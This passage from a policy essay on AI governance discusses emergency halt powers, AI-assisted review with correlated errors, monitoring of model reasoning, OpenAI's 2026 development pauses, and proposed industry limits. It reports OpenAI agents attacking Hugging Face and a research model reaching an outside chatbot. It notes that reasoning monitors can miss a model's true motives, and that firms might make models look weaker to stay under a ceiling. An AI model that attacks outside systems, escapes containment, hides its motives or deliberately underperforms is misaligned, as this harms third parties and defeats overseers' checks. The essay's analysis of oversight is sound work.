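A permanent body with its own staff can act quickly because it doesn't have to learn the subject first, as specialist tribunals show. Putting an expiry date on its decisions then forces a slower review of them.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can restrict the sale of a financial product without consulting anyone first, but the restriction lasts at most 12 months and the authority cannot simply renew it. In January 2020 it used this power to ban firms from mass-marketing speculative mini-bonds, which are risky loans from small investors to companies. It then consulted the public and made the ban permanent a year later. The main drawback of the design is that sellers lost business before they could argue their case.

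The authority had the legal power to act within days, but it used that power late. London Capital & Finance collapsed in January 2019 owing about £237 million to more than 11,000 people who had bought its mini-bonds, and the ban came eleven months later. The delay came from the time the authority took to notice the problem and decide to act.

An AI regulator could have a similar power to halt a model for 30 days, and the halt would then end unless a court or legislature confirmed it. Someone other than the regulator has to make the decision to confirm it, since emergency powers tend to last when the official who holds them can also renew them. The regulator would also need information from inside the companies before an emergency, because 30 days is too short to hire experts and learn how an unfamiliar model works.

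### AI assistance for reviewers

AI can also make each hour of checking more useful. If an hour of checking with good software cuts the chance of a mistake from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent, it saves 15 instead of 10 in the earlier example. A government can adopt this approach without a rival's agreement and not fall behind.

Since 2022, staff of the US House of Representatives have had a tool called the Comparative Print Suite, which shows how a bill would change existing law and how two versions of a bill differ. Staff used to spend hours marking up these changes by hand. The tool helps most when leaders release a long bill shortly before a vote. Staff can check any line against the law itself, so a mistake is fairly easy to find. A summary of the bill's economic effects would save more time but be much harder to check.

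The saving depends on whether the checker makes the same mistakes as the system it checks. Suppose a system handles 1,000 cases and gets 20 wrong.

| Who checks the 1,000 cases | Mistakes left |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 20 |
| A person who catches 60 per cent of mistakes | 8 |
| Software that catches 90 per cent of mistakes | 2 |
| The same software, if half the mistakes come from a source it shares | 11 |

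In the last case, the software misses all ten mistakes from the shared source and one of the other ten, so it does worse than the person it might replace. A tester who used only the other kind of mistake would still measure a catch rate of 90 per cent and see no problem.

An analysis and the check on it can share a source of error, such as the same database, training data or developer. At Minab, a second program that read only the target database would have repeated the database's error, whatever the program's design. Checkers therefore need different information more than a different model.

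OpenAI's monitoring partly meets this requirement. Some of its monitors read the reasoning a model writes down, but Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, acknowledged that this reasoning does not always accurately reflect the model's motives, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Detectors that read internal activity and records of what a model did on the network each provide a separate kind of evidence. But OpenAI expects its models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. If these models learned similar habits from similar training, they could overlook the same behaviour.

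Automation bias may also make human reviewers less careful once software has checked a case. An institution can measure this by adding known mistakes to real cases, including some that the software has wrongly approved, and counting how many the reviewers find.

### Slowing the machines

All of these designs try to help people keep up. Developers could also slow AI itself, and OpenAI did so twice in 2026.

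| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI discovers its agents' attack on Hugging Face and halts some work |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and is keeping its largest planned run on hold |
| 20 September | A research model reaches an outside chatbot |
| 25 September | OpenAI says it has stopped running its most capable models |
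| 1 October | The second pause ends |
| 22 November | Pachocki proposes shared limits |
| 30 November | Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, call for agreed limits |
| 4 December | Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replies |

OpenAI ended its second pause once it had fixed the gap and tested the repair. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* explains how it now contains models during research, and frontier training no longer has live internet access. The pauses gave engineers time to repair particular faults but gave legislators and courts little time. The first lasted two weeks, and the public learned of it only afterwards.

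OpenAI had also set itself a limit in advance. Its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, commits it to "halt further development" when a model reaches a "Critical" level of risk, until it has specified adequate safeguards. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reports that some experts thought the models behind the July attack might already have passed that level. In August the company said that Astra, a model then in development, might meet the threshold for cyberattacks. It kept many jobs on hold but let others continue under stricter security. One weakness is that OpenAI both wrote the limit and judges whether a model has crossed it. The framework is voluntary, although the EU's AI Act requires frontier developers to have such a policy.

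A company that pauses alone also gives its rivals time to catch up. Anthropic said in August that its own safeguards were strong enough to make a pause unnecessary. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic stopped altogether, and that the main developers signed a joint letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Altman and Brockman later wrote that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost". An agreement could spread this burden, but agreements between competitors raise legal problems. TechSpot reports that Altman's support for a call by Anthropic's chief executive to slow down had already helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit.

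Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Altman and Brockman want companies to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, and to show adequate safeguards before each step up. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that Pachocki proposed *perplexity* as the measure. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of text after pretraining, the first stage of training. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments, so a lower score means better prediction.

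Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on private code that OpenAI keeps out of training, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems when the loss reached about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. Under Pachocki's plan, companies would not cross the first limit until their methods of monitoring AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone.

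Kaplan raised two problems with this measure. Each company tests on its own code, so a loss of 0.8 at one is not comparable with 0.8 at another. The measure also does not reflect what happens after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. A limit on pretraining alone could push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

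A shared test would solve the first problem if an outside body kept the text secret and ran it on every model. But under a ceiling, a company that wanted to keep going would have a reason to make its model look worse, the opposite of ordinary cheating on benchmarks. The outside body would have to check that the model it tested was the one the company used, and it would need a second measure that covered later training.

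Kaplan's reply also proposes evaluators who work inside the companies. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Embedded evaluators can examine a problem sooner than a regulator who has to ask for access, but they would become an institution of restraint only if their objection could stop a run. Altman and Brockman's essay names no outside body to verify the limits, though OpenAI has separately said it supports compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop.

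### Preparing before the pace increases

Slowing AI development gives institutions more time to make a decision, while preparation lets them do some of the deliberating before the decision arises. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue against leaving all of these problems to highly capable AI, even if it could later solve them better than people can now. Some challenges will arrive before such AI does, they write, and some solutions are possible only beforehand. Their examples are agreements to share power and the reform of slow institutions.

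Agreements to share power are easier to reach while nobody knows who will lead. Suppose three rivals have equal chances of winning a prize worth 99, and the losers get nothing. Each wins 33 on average, so a rival that dislikes risk would prefer a guaranteed share of 33. If one rival's chance rises to 90 per cent, its average rises to about 89, and it has little reason to accept 33. This assumes that the leader cares mainly about its own share and does not fear what the others might do to stop it.

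MacAskill and Moorhouse's proposals include spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries, and building AI tools for forecasting, negotiation and advice before governments urgently need them. An official who has used a tool on ordinary business for two years has some idea of where it goes wrong. MacAskill and Moorhouse also want officials to understand the likely challenges early, so that they need less time to catch up when they have to make a decision.

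Preparing early is difficult because a technology's effects are hard to predict before it is widely used, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma. Early preparation therefore works best for things that will be useful whatever happens, such as trained staff, working contacts with rival governments and a procedure for recalling a legislature at short notice. Detailed rules for particular kinds of AI are riskier, as the EU found when ChatGPT did not fit its draft law. A parliament can also rehearse an emergency decision in an afternoon, using an AI-written briefing that contains several deliberate mistakes. Timing how long members take to find the mistakes would help them decide how much time to demand in a real emergency.
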